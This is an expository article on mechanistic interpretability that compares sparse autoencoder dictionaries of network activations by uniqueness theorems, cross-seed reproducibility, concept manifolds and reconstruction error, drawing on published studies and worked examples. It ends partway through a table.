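# Criteria for choosing one dictionary decomposition of a neural network's activations over others

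## What a dictionary decomposition is and why many can fit

A dictionary decomposition expresses a neural network's internal state as a weighted sum of a few directions from a longer list, called the dictionary, that an analyst has learned from data. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the internal steps that produce a network's behavior, use these decompositions because the raw internal state is a long row of unlabeled numbers. But many different dictionaries reconstruct the same internal states about equally well, so anyone who wants to interpret the directions needs a reason to prefer one dictionary to the rest.

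An activation vector is the list of numbers a network holds at one layer while it processes one input or, in a language model, one token (a word or a fragment of a word). In a layer with 512 neurons, the vector has one entry per neuron, so it is a point in a 512-dimensional space. Running a language model over a large body of text produces one such point per token.

The neurons themselves are the obvious first candidates for the parts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires only for one visual feature, such as the color red or a left-facing curve. Real neurons are mostly less specific. In a small language model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call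 neurons that respond to unrelated things polysemantic. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives a sense of how common they are. GPT-4 could write a short explanation capturing more than half the variance for under 2% of the neurons in the earlier language model GPT-2 (5,203 of roughly 307,000).

Elhage and colleagues explain this with the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, so if a network gives each of more than n features its own direction, some directions must overlap. Reading out one feature then also picks up a little of the features whose directions overlap with its own. This interference does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features then rarely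 occur together.

In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example with three feature directions in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another. If only one feature is active, with strength t, the readout is t along its own direction and −t/2 along each of the other two. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readouts, so the values of all three features are recovered exactly from two dimensions. If all three features are active with equal strength, their vectors sum to zero, which is also the result when no feature is active, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

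Polysemantic neurons alone do not establish superposition. Shi and colleagues take two features stored along perpendicular directions, one per neuron, and rotate both directions by 45 degrees. Both neurons then respond to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost. So a polysemantic neuron is good evidence that the neuron axes are the wrong list of directions, but much weaker evidence about how many directions belong on the right list, or which ones.

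*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that the field has no satisfactory formal definition of a feature, and that many researchers now call an entry in a learned dictionary a "latent" because "feature" has come to mean several things. Here, "feature" means a property or direction that the network itself is thought to use, and "latent" means an entry in the learned dictionary. Whether latents match features is an open question, and using one word for both would assume that they do.

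### The sparse autoencoder

The usual tool for learning a dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild activation vectors from a few active latents. It has an encoder, which computes how active each latent is, and a decoder, which turns those values back into an activation vector. In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, for an activation vector x:

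f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here f(x) is a list of m latent values, usually with m larger than the number of entries in x, and σ is a function such as the ReLU that keeps the values from going negative. Each column of W_dec is one latent's decoder direction, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The b terms are constant offsets. Training adjusts all of these to minimize a loss with two parts:

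loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

The first part is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation vector and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty on codes that are not sparse. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error, so raising λ makes fewer latents active but worsens the reconstruction.

Bricken and colleagues took S to be the sum of the latent values (the L1 penalty). Ideally, an analyst would minimize the number of active latents, whose average over inputs is called L0. But this count changes only in whole-number jumps, so it gives gradient-based training no useful gradient, and finding the code with the fewest active entries is NP-hard in general. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, describe the L1 problem as in some sense the closest convex approximation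 to minimizing the count. Using the L1 penalty also requires a convention that fixes the length of the decoder directions. Otherwise, training could shrink every latent value and lengthen every direction to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making the code sparser.

A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder that computes all its values, keeps the k largest in absolute size and sets the others to zero. Training then minimizes only reconstruction error. The analyst chooses k directly instead of controlling sparsity indirectly through λ.

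Bricken and colleagues chose this fairly weak method on purpose. They tried several stronger sparse coding algorithms but worried, among other things, that a powerful algorithm might extract features from the activations that the network itself can't recover. An SAE's encoder is built much like one of the network's own layers, so it should be about as good as the network at recovering features. This concern is sensible, but it is about what the network can do, and no term in the loss function reflects it.

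### True features and canonical units

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on eight billion activation vectors from a 512-neuron layer. Larger dictionaries tended to return finer-grained latents. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting and conjectured that there is an idealized set of "true features" that dictionary learning would return if the dictionary could be arbitrarily large. Smaller dictionaries would summarize the same features more coarsely, so the choice of size would matter less than it seems to.

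They were agnostic about whether networks are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact. They also looked for a single number that would distinguish a good dictionary from a bad one, as loss on held-out data does for models elsewhere in machine learning, but reported finding nothing satisfactory. Instead, they used a combination of manual inspection, how often latents fired, reconstruction error, and toy models where they knew the right answer beforehand.

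Leask and colleagues later spelled out what the hope would require. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there are no alternative versions of it), complete (no necessary feature is missing) and atomic (none of its members breaks down into smaller ones). Their experiments, on GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents and two dictionaries for a larger model, led them to doubt that SAEs find such a set.

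The definition is useful partly because a dictionary can meet some of its three conditions without meeting the others. Sharkey and colleagues note that making a dictionary ever larger and sparser to reduce the error eventually produces one latent per data point. That dictionary reconstructs the data perfectly with only one latent active at a time, but it is useless because it merely lists the data again.

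### One point, many codes

A dictionary of three directions in the plane is enough to show how the ambiguity arises. Take

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (1, 1)/√2

and ask how to write the point (1, 1). Adding d₁ and d₂ gives it exactly. So does d₃ alone, with weight √2. So does any blend of the two, such as half of d₁, half of d₂ and 1/√2 of d₃. The reconstruction error is zero in every case, so it cannot choose among them, and what does choose is whatever further preference the analyst adds.

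| Code (weights on d₁, d₂, d₃) | Active entries | Sum of weights | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 0, √2) | 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| (½, ½, 1/√2) | 3 | 1.71 | 1 |

Someone who counts active entries picks d₃ alone, and so does someone who minimizes the sum of the weights. Someone who minimizes the sum of squares picks the blend that uses all three directions. That last preference has a long history in linear algebra and some real attractions. Bruckstein and colleagues observe that any strictly convex measure of cost guarantees a single best solution, and for the sum of squares an explicit formula gives it. Uniqueness, in other words, is cheap. One can always buy it by adding a preference, and the fact that a preference yields one answer does not show that the answer is about anything. (The philosopher W. V. Quine argued something similar about translation,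 where rival manuals can fit all the evidence.)

### When a sparse code is unique

Sparsity is better justified than most preferences because a theorem supports it. The theorem uses the spark of a dictionary, which is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with all weights nonzero, equals the zero vector. Bruckstein and colleagues state in their review that if a point has an exact code with k active entries, and the spark is greater than 2k, then every other exact code for that point has more active entries.

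The proof starts with two different codes that rebuild the same point. Their difference is a set of weights, not all zero, whose weighted sum of directions is the zero vector. By the definition of spark, this difference has at least as many nonzero entries as the spark. It also has no more nonzero entries than the two codes combined. So if the first code has k active entries, the second has at least spark − k, which is more than k when the spark exceeds 2k.

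In the example, any two of the three directions are independent, but all three together are dependent, since d₁ + d₂ − √2 d₃ = 0. So the spark is 3. For k = 1 the condition holds (3 is greater than 2), and a point with a one-entry code has no other one-entry code. This is why d₃ alone is the unique sparsest code for (1, 1). For k = 2 the condition requires a spark above 4, so it fails, and sparsest codes are not always unique. The point (2, 1), for example, has no one-entry code, and its two-entry codes include 2d₁ + d₂ and d₁ + √2 d₃. Both are exact and use only positive weights, as an SAE must, so counting active entries can't decide between them.

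Uniqueness is easier to guarantee in high dimensions, because the spark of a dictionary in n dimensions can be as large as n + 1. Bruckstein and colleagues note that randomly drawn directions reach this value with probability one. For a random dictionary on a 512-neuron layer, exact codes with up to 256 active entries would therefore be unique. But learned dictionaries are not random. Bricken and colleagues found that latents for similar things have decoder directions at small angles to one another. Computing the spark of an actual dictionary is also NP-hard, so Wang and colleagues list easier substitutes such as mutual coherence, the largest overlap between any two directions.

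The theorem also concerns exact codes, but SAEs only approximate activations. If we move the point slightly, to (1, 0.9), and keep the same three directions, the result depends on how strongly we penalize the weights. Minimizing squared error plus λ times the sum of the weights gives a code that is mostly d₃ with a little d₁ when λ is below about 0.34, and only d₃ above that. The number of parts attributed to the same point therefore depends on λ, which the analyst chooses.

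### When the dictionary is unknown

So far the three directions were given, and the only question was which of them to use. An analyst studying a language model has only the activation vectors and must infer both the directions and the codes from them.

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that this harder problem can have a unique answer too, up to the order and scale of the directions, which no data could determine. They assume that a dictionary of m directions with a spark above 2k generated every data point, with at most k directions active each time. Given enough varied samples, that dictionary is identifiable, meaning that any dictionary of m directions that rebuilds all the data exactly with at most k active entries per point is the original one, reordered and rescaled.

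In the general case, one version of the theorem requires k + 1 random samples from every possible set of k active directions. With 4,096 directions and only three active at a time, there are about 11.4 billion such sets, so the guarantee requires some 46 billion samples, several times the eight billion that Bricken and colleagues used. This number is sufficient but may be far more than necessary. *On the Uniqueness and Stability of Dictionaries for Sparse Representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2019) shows that some or all of the original directions remain recoverable from noisy data even if the spark condition fails, the analyst guesses too large a dictionary, or far fewer combinations of directions appear in the data.

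The remaining assumption, that the data really were generated sparsely from a dictionary, matters most. Suppose a network uses d₁ and d₂ as its two features, and they always occur together with equal strength. Every activation vector then lies on the diagonal, and a dictionary containing only d₃ rebuilds all of them with one active latent instead of two. A sparsity criterion will select that dictionary even though the network uses two features. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, makes the general point that no objective based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate features that always co-occur. Sparsity singles out a set of axes only when the data mostly fall along them, so it also fails to identify the features when both are active on nearly every input at independent strengths. In that case, rotating the pair of directions gives another dictionary that rebuilds the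 data just as well with just as many active latents.

Nobody has shown that the activations of a trained language model meet the conditions of these theorems, and there is no list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against. According to Shi and colleagues, such a theorem applies to a real network only if its assumptions hold or a further result shows that its conclusion survives when they fail. A recognizable label on a latent doesn't establish either condition. Hillar and Sommer's theorem also requires a dictionary that reconstructs the data perfectly, which trained SAEs don't do. Garfinkle and Hillar allow for error, but their guarantee is also about recovering an original dictionary from which the data were sparsely built. Wang and colleagues point out that, in practice, the latents an SAE learns often vary with the random seed, the number that sets a training run's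 starting weights.

Reconstruction and sparsity may therefore not be enough to choose one dictionary over another. Researchers have proposed other criteria, including how short a description of the activations a dictionary allows and how it affects the network's output. Three questions apply to each of these criteria.

A reasonable criterion can still leave several dictionaries tied, as counting active entries does at the point (2, 1).

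A criterion may depend on settings that the analyst chooses. For example, the loss of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has no minimum until someone sets the dictionary size and either the sparsity penalty λ or the number of active features k. If the best-scoring decomposition changes with these settings, the criterion still leaves the choice to the analyst.

To count as a discovery about how a network represents a point, the dictionary a criterion prefers has to agree with something that played no part in selecting it, such as a generating dictionary known in advance, the network's behavior when someone intervenes on a latent, or the result of the same procedure on a separately trained network. Minimizing the sum of squared weights in the example picks exactly one code and has no parameter to set, but nobody would take the resulting blend of all three directions as such a discovery.

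## Training the same dictionary twice

The simplest test of a dictionary is to train it again with a different random seed and see whether the same latents appear. The seed is unrelated to the network under study, so if a latent appears only with some seeds, its appearance depends partly on something other than the network.

A dictionary's latents have no natural order, so latent 12 in one run may correspond to latent 9,071 in another. To compare two dictionaries, researchers pair their latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two that are perpendicular. Most then count a pair as the same latent if its similarity exceeds a threshold.

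Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs trained on the same data in the same order, with only their starting weights differing. They paired latents across SAEs using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They did this once with the decoder directions and once with the encoder directions, the vectors that the encoder uses to detect each latent. They counted a latent as shared only if both pairings matched it to the same latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. In SAEs with 32,768 latents on a feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, 42% of latents were shared. In SAEs with 131,000 latents on a feedforward layer of the much larger Llama 3 8B, 30% were.

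Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in an average run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that falls to zero.

Many of these orphans look interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting where it was active. The latent it was paired with in the other run had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer, often non-English words. So a single run misses interpretable latents that another run finds. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to decompose the activations but not a complete list of what the model uses.

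### Why the published figures differ

Later experiments gave numbers that look much better. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, score a pair of dictionaries A and A′, each with m latents, by

PW-MCC(A, A′) = (1/m) · max over pairings σ of Σᵢ |cos(aᵢ, a′_σ(i))|

The similarity between dictionaries from two training runs can be measured by finding the best one-to-one pairing of their vectors and averaging the absolute cosine over all pairs. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M reached about 0.80.

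The 0.80 is a mean similarity, not the share of latents that the two dictionaries have in common. Every pair could have a cosine of 0.8, or 70% of pairs could match exactly while the other 30% have a cosine of 0.33. In the TopK runs that Song and colleagues broke down, 83% of pairs had a cosine above 0.58. They tried many training settings for each kind of SAE and kept the one with the highest score, so 0.80 is closer to what tuning can achieve than to what a typical run gives.

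*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one run, it counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of them. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) used the same threshold on three runs for the smaller Pythia-70M and counted the latents with a match in both other runs.

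| Experiment | Model and site | Latents | What the figure measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, feedforward layer | 131,000 | Share of latents with one partner by both encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, feedforward layer | 32,768 | Same | 42% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, residual stream | 16,384 | Mean cosine of paired latents | 0.80 |
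| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | Average share of other runs with a match | 75% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, residual stream | 8,192 | Share of latents with a match in both other runs (k = 64) | 64% |

(The residual stream is the running sum that each layer of the network reads from and adds to.)

Some of the gap comes from differences in what people counted. For instance, the 42% and 0.80 figures both come from Pythia-160M, so a difference in model can't explain the contrast between them. Requiring a one-to-one pairing seems to matter little. Paulo and Belrose found almost the same share of latents when they took each latent's nearest neighbor instead, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two rules pick out nearly identical sets. Paulo and Belrose did see the overlap fall when they added latents to the dictionary or let more of them be active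 at once, and rise with longer training. The Llama dictionary was the largest of the five and gave the lowest figure, but it also came from the largest model. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time across all the set-ups, so it isn't possible to say how much of the gap each one explains.

Results also differ on which kind of SAE reproduces best. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with ReLU SAEs trained on the L1 penalty than with TopK SAEs, even at equal sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues also found ReLU more reproducible, though their ReLU SAE explained 83% of the variance in the activations and their TopK SAE explained 89%. With about 62 latents active, 81% of the ReLU SAE's latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs, against 52% for TopK with 64 active. Song and colleagues, however, ranked TopK highest of seven variants. They tuned each variant separately, and they found that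 the standard ReLU SAE had many latents that rarely fire and rarely recur, which lowers its mean reproducibility. Neither fact fully explains why their ranking differs.

### What stable and unstable latents respond to

The average reappearance rate is 75%, but few latents reappear at close to that rate. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable, with relatively few in the middle of the range. As training increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell and then leveled off at around 8%.

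Stable and unstable latents respond to different kinds of text. A language model described the unstable latents mostly as spelling patterns, such as words that start with "Tor" or end in "-el". It more often described stable latents as phrases and their roles, such as "so as to" and similar ways of stating a purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. GPT-5 correctly identified a latent's group from its description alone in 88 of 100 cases. Some stable latents also respond to spellings, though, such as names that start with "Mc".

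To compare how much stable and unstable latents matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set latents from each group to zero in separate tests. They measured how much variance the reduced reconstruction still explained, and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token when it ran on that reconstruction. Unstable latents fire less often, on 0.18% of tokens against 0.44% for stable ones, so the experimenters removed four unstable latents for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Going by the average firing rates, this deleted about 1.6 times as many activations as removing the stable latents did. Removing stable latents still did far more damage on both measures.

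Another experiment suggests that unstable latents are still useful. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of many runs, dropped near-duplicates, built a new dictionary from the ones that recurred most often and trained it briefly. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE, so an analyst who can train several SAEs can gain stability with little loss of reconstruction quality. During the brief training, however, some of the new dictionary's latents drifted toward directions that recur less often. Reconstruction error alone drove this drift, so those directions must improve reconstruction somewhat.

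### Many tilings of one plane

The unstable latents also lie in a shared subspace that stays much the same across seeds, even though their individual directions change. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the decoder directions of the unstable latents effectively spanned 59–65% of the available dimensions, compared with 80–81% for the stable ones. The main axes of the unstable group in one run accounted for the unstable latents of other runs nearly as well as those runs' own axes did.

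This can happen when a concept occupies a plane. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found such a concept by grouping the latents of GPT-2 SAEs with similar decoder directions. One group responded to days of the week. When the researchers rebuilt activations from that group alone, the seven days lay in calendar order around a circle.

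Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its axes splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. A circle is irreducible because a point's horizontal position constrains its vertical position and most points need both coordinates. They also tested whether networks use the circle. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", moved the activation's position on the circle to that of another day, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day.

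Suppose an SAE covers such a plane with three decoder directions, 120 degrees apart. Any point in the plane is a weighted sum of the two directions on either side of it, with no negative weights, so the error is zero and at most two latents are active. If we rotate all three directions by 60 degrees, the error is still zero, and the average sparsity is unchanged if the data fill the circle evenly. But each new direction is 60 degrees from the nearest old one, so their cosine is 0.5, below the threshold of 0.7. A comparison of the two runs would therefore match no latents, even though both runs found the same plane.

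In practice an SAE will probably use more than two latents for a plane. Engels and colleagues point out that with only two, both have to be active to rebuild a typical point, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Training therefore tends to produce many directions that each handle one stretch of the circle. With seven evenly spaced directions and one active at a time, the error averages about 6% of the squared length, however we rotate the set. But every rotated direction is within 26 degrees of an old one, a cosine of at least 0.90, so the usual threshold would count all seven as reproduced. Whether the same freedom to rotate shows up as instability therefore depends on how many latents share the plane.

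Gerasimov and colleagues tested the mechanism on artificial data with a known dictionary of 100 directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty were unrestricted and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs trained on sums of eight of these directions recovered the unrestricted ones on nearly every run, but the directions in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. So a free choice of directions within a shared subspace is enough to produce the pattern. They say this doesn't prove that the same mechanism causes every unstable latent in a real language model.

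Agreement between runs on GPT-2 also calls for caution because the unstable latents span about 60% of the space, far more than a plane does in 32 dimensions. A random subspace that large would capture about 60% of the squared length of an arbitrary vector, so some agreement would arise by chance.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from planes to curves and curved surfaces in general, called concept manifolds. In this model, an activation vector is a sum of points, one from each of a few manifolds, instead of a sum of weighted directions. An SAE captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of latents rebuilds every point on it, and the number of latents in the group is no larger than the dimension of the flat space around the manifold. Otherwise the latents tile the manifold, each active on only part of it. Bhalla and colleagues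 call this shattering if the tiles are nearly separate, and dilution if they overlap heavily but no compact group rebuilds the whole manifold.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and looked at concepts such as colors, temperatures and years. Reconstruction kept improving as they added latents well past the number of dimensions each manifold needed, which indicates dilution. Most of the SAEs covered the years with some latents that fired every tenth year and others that marked the decade. The kind of SAE also affected the shape of the tiles. For days of the week, TopK SAEs divided the space by angle, while L1 SAEs divided it along straight boundaries. They infer that seeds disagree because many tilings of one manifold are equally valid. If they are right, no latent in a tiling is a better candidate for a unit than the others, and the thing to look for is the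 whole group.

The days of the week may be a poorer example of this than they seem. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved activations around the weekday circle at an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The response in later layers changed little near each day and rapidly between days. When they subtracted the shift that a context gives to all seven days alike, activations from ordinary web text formed seven clusters.

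Engels and colleagues had found that phrases like "very early on Monday" push the activation toward Sunday, which suggested that the gaps between days encode time. Gupta and colleagues saw the same push, but phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. If the days really are seven separate points, the choice of tiling isn't arbitrary, because seven directions aimed at the days can reconstruct each one with a single latent, while a rotated set can't. Color and other concepts that vary continuously would leave more room for rotation, but Gupta and colleagues did not test those.

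Lim and colleagues found that latents in more crowded parts of a dictionary recurred more often, which is harder to reconcile with the tiling account. A latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbors was the best single predictor of whether it would recur. They had expected crowded latents to recur less often, since a crowded region should leave more freedom to rotate.

The seven-direction example suggests that a crowded latent may pass the threshold by matching a neighbor of its true counterpart. Lim and colleagues checked for this by comparing when the matched latents fired. The median correlation between matched latents was 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03, so most crowded latents do seem to match their true counterparts. Some unstable latents may still be arbitrary axes in a shared subspace, especially if few latents cover it, but crowding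 by itself isn't a sign of that.

### When the codes are determined too

So far, agreement has meant that two runs have similar decoder directions. An analyst who interprets a particular input also needs both runs to use the same latents on that input. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, put both requirements into a definition of statistical identifiability. Take two SAEs trained independently on unlimited data, with encoders f and f′ and dictionaries D and D′. The SAE is nearly identifiable if, for some small ε_z and ε_D,

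‖f(x) − Π f′(x)‖ ≤ ε_z for almost every x, and ‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D

where Π reorders the latents and may flip their signs. The definition doesn't mention true features, so anyone with two training runs can measure how close they come to meeting it.

The condition on the codes is not redundant. Nelson and colleagues prove that there are dictionaries for which any continuous encoder has a rival with the same reconstruction accuracy that activates different latents on some inputs. Their proof places four directions in one plane, for example

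d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (2, 1)/√5, d₄ = (1, 2)/√5

The point (1, 1) equals both d₁ + d₂ and 0.745 d₃ + 0.745 d₄, so it has two exact codes, each with two active entries. If weights may be negative, either pair can represent every point in the plane exactly. One encoder can use d₁ and d₂ everywhere while another uses d₃ and d₄, so even a dictionary that is identical on every run may not determine the codes. The construction is deliberately awkward, and the theorem doesn't imply that trained dictionaries look like this.

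A classical way to exclude such cases is the restricted isometry property. It requires that, for every code z with few active entries,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

so that decoding roughly preserves length. Like the spark condition, this keeps two codes from producing the same point, provided that δ is below 1 and the condition covers their difference. In the four-direction example, the weights (1, 1, −0.745, −0.745) decode to zero, so the condition fails.

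A dictionary of realistic size has too many possible combinations of latents to check them all. Nelson and colleagues therefore require the condition only for each set of latents active on at least one of two actual inputs. They call this the approximate restricted isometry property. If two SAEs satisfy it and have low reconstruction error, and the data contain enough different combinations of latents, their dictionaries and codes nearly agree, and the difference goes to zero as the error does.

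While translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, the three researchers found that one of their assumptions, a condition on how varied the codes must be, was too weak. The corrected condition requires the strengths of the latents in each active set to vary enough to fill some region of the possible values.

They then changed the TopK SAE in three ways. They let latents take negative values, which removes the need for separate latents that point in opposite directions. They added a penalty that pushes latents that are likely to be active together toward perpendicular directions. And they replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its output over five steps. The table gives results for Pythia-160M with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active. Overlap is the number of latents active in both runs on the same input, divided by the number active in either.

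| SAE | Reconstruction error | Overlap of active latents | Mean decoder cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| With negative values | 0.177 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| With negative values and penalty | 0.179 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| With all three changes | 0.148 | 0.38 | 0.80 |

In the table's plain TopK row, the mean cosine of 0.81 is about the level that Song and colleagues reached, but the overlap of 0.40 means that two runs share only about 23 of their 40 active latents on a typical input. Allowing negative values raises that to about 31. The penalty, the change that the theorem motivates, lowers it to about 28, and the multistep encoder removes the rest of the gain but gives the best reconstruction. On activations from an image model, however, the penalty raised the overlap from 0.52 to 0.59.

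On artificial data built from a known dictionary, the version with all three changes reached an overlap of 0.997, compared with 0.11 for plain TopK. So the method works when the data are sparse sums of fixed directions. Nelson and colleagues attribute the shortfall on real activations mostly to training difficulties, but say the dictionaries may also be too small. The activations may also not be sparse sums of fixed directions, as the work on manifolds suggests, in which case better training wouldn't remove the shortfall.

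### Reproducibility as a criterion

Nelson and colleagues call identifiability a bare minimum for interpretability, because two different accounts of a network's mechanism can't both be correct. This argument is convincing when applied to a claim that one particular latent is a unit of the network's computation. If that latent disappears when the dictionary is retrained with another seed, the claim needs other evidence.

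But failing to recur doesn't show that a latent is wrong. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data built from 80 known directions. The learned directions matched the true ones with a mean cosine of 0.95, but those from two runs matched each other at only 0.77. The spare latents produced several good copies of each true direction, and the runs differed in which copies they had. A dictionary that is too small can also cause disagreement, because different runs may use their limited latents for different true features. Either effect could explain why so many of the orphans that Paulo and Belrose found were interpretable.

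Recurring is also weak evidence that a latent is right. Principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular axes along which data vary most, returns the same axes on every run over the same data (unless the data vary equally along two of them). But it can't return more directions than the space has dimensions, so it must miss most of the features under superposition. A sparse dictionary can also repeat an error under every seed. For example, the preference for sparsity will tend to merge two features that always occur together.

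Dictionaries are even easier to match when they share a seed. Paulo and Belrose learned that Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, used one seed throughout, so matches between its dictionaries may partly reflect shared starting weights. Most experiments that varied the seed still kept the data order fixed, which Lim and colleagues say probably makes latents easier to match. None of this work tests agreement between separately trained networks, which is a harder comparison.

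As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, and the share of stable latents fell sharply. Part of what recurs must therefore come from what GPT-2 learned, rather than from the SAE training method alone. The control doesn't establish whether the recurring latents are the parts that GPT-2 computes with.

The analyst's settings also have a large effect on how many latents are stable. When Lim and colleagues raised the number of active latents from 64 to 256, the share of stable latents fell from 64% to 3%, partly because most latents then hardly fired. In the GPT-2 experiments, going from 32 active latents to 80 lowered the stable share from 62% to 50% but raised the explained variance from 86% to 90%. Someone who chose a dictionary by reproducibility alone would keep few latents active and accept a worse reconstruction, with no limit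 on how much worse it could be.

If a latent recurs in nearly every run, that is at least a reason to trust its direction over a seed-dependent alternative. Reproducibility gives no such reason to prefer one unstable latent over another. If two runs cover the same plane with different sets of three directions, only the plane is common to both.

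## Reconstruction and the dictionaries that fit well but are wrong

Every SAE is trained to reduce reconstruction error, which researchers usually report as explained variance. With E for an average over inputs,

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

Always guessing the average activation vector scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1.

Reconstruction error can't be used to choose a dictionary if any number of latents may be active. Any 512 linearly independent directions can reconstruct every vector in a 512-neuron layer exactly if weights may be negative. Both the neurons themselves and 512 random directions meet this condition. An SAE's weights can't be negative, but it can also reconstruct every vector exactly with 1,024 latents by including the opposite of each direction.

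The problem remains even if only one feature is ever active at a time. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that in this limiting case the error is zero whenever the SAE rebuilds each feature's direction correctly, and that some zero-error solutions contain none of the true features. For example, let the features be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and give an SAE three latents with the directions

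(1, 1)/√2, (1, −1)/√2, (−1, 1)/√2

The first two latents rebuild (1, 0), and the first and third rebuild (0, 1). The reconstruction error is zero, but every latent is at least 45 degrees from both features. Tang and colleagues propose fixing some latents to feature directions, which requires knowing those features beforehand.

In this example, limiting the number of active latents per input also solves the problem, because the wrong dictionary needs two and the correct one needs only one. This is why researchers usually plot explained variance against L0 and prefer the SAE that reconstructs better at equal sparsity.

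### When L0 is too low

Even at equal sparsity, a wrong dictionary can reconstruct activations better than the correct one. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial activations from five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each feature was active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. One feature, f₀, tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE trained with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features.

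They then started a second SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. (L0 can be a fraction because they used BatchTopK, which keeps the largest latent values across a whole batch of inputs, so L0 is an average per input.) Training moved this SAE away from the correct solution. The latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of f₀. When f₀ instead tended to be absent when the other features were present, these latents gained a negative component of f₀.

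An example with two features shows why. Suppose f₀ and f₁ are perpendicular, have strength 1 and are each active on half of the inputs. f₀ is active 80% of the time when f₁ is active and 20% of the time when it isn't. The true L0 is 1, but the SAE has an L0 of only 0.5, all of it from the latent for f₁. Any component along f₀ in the SAE's reconstruction must therefore come from its constant offset or from that latent.

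| What the SAE adds along f₀ | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
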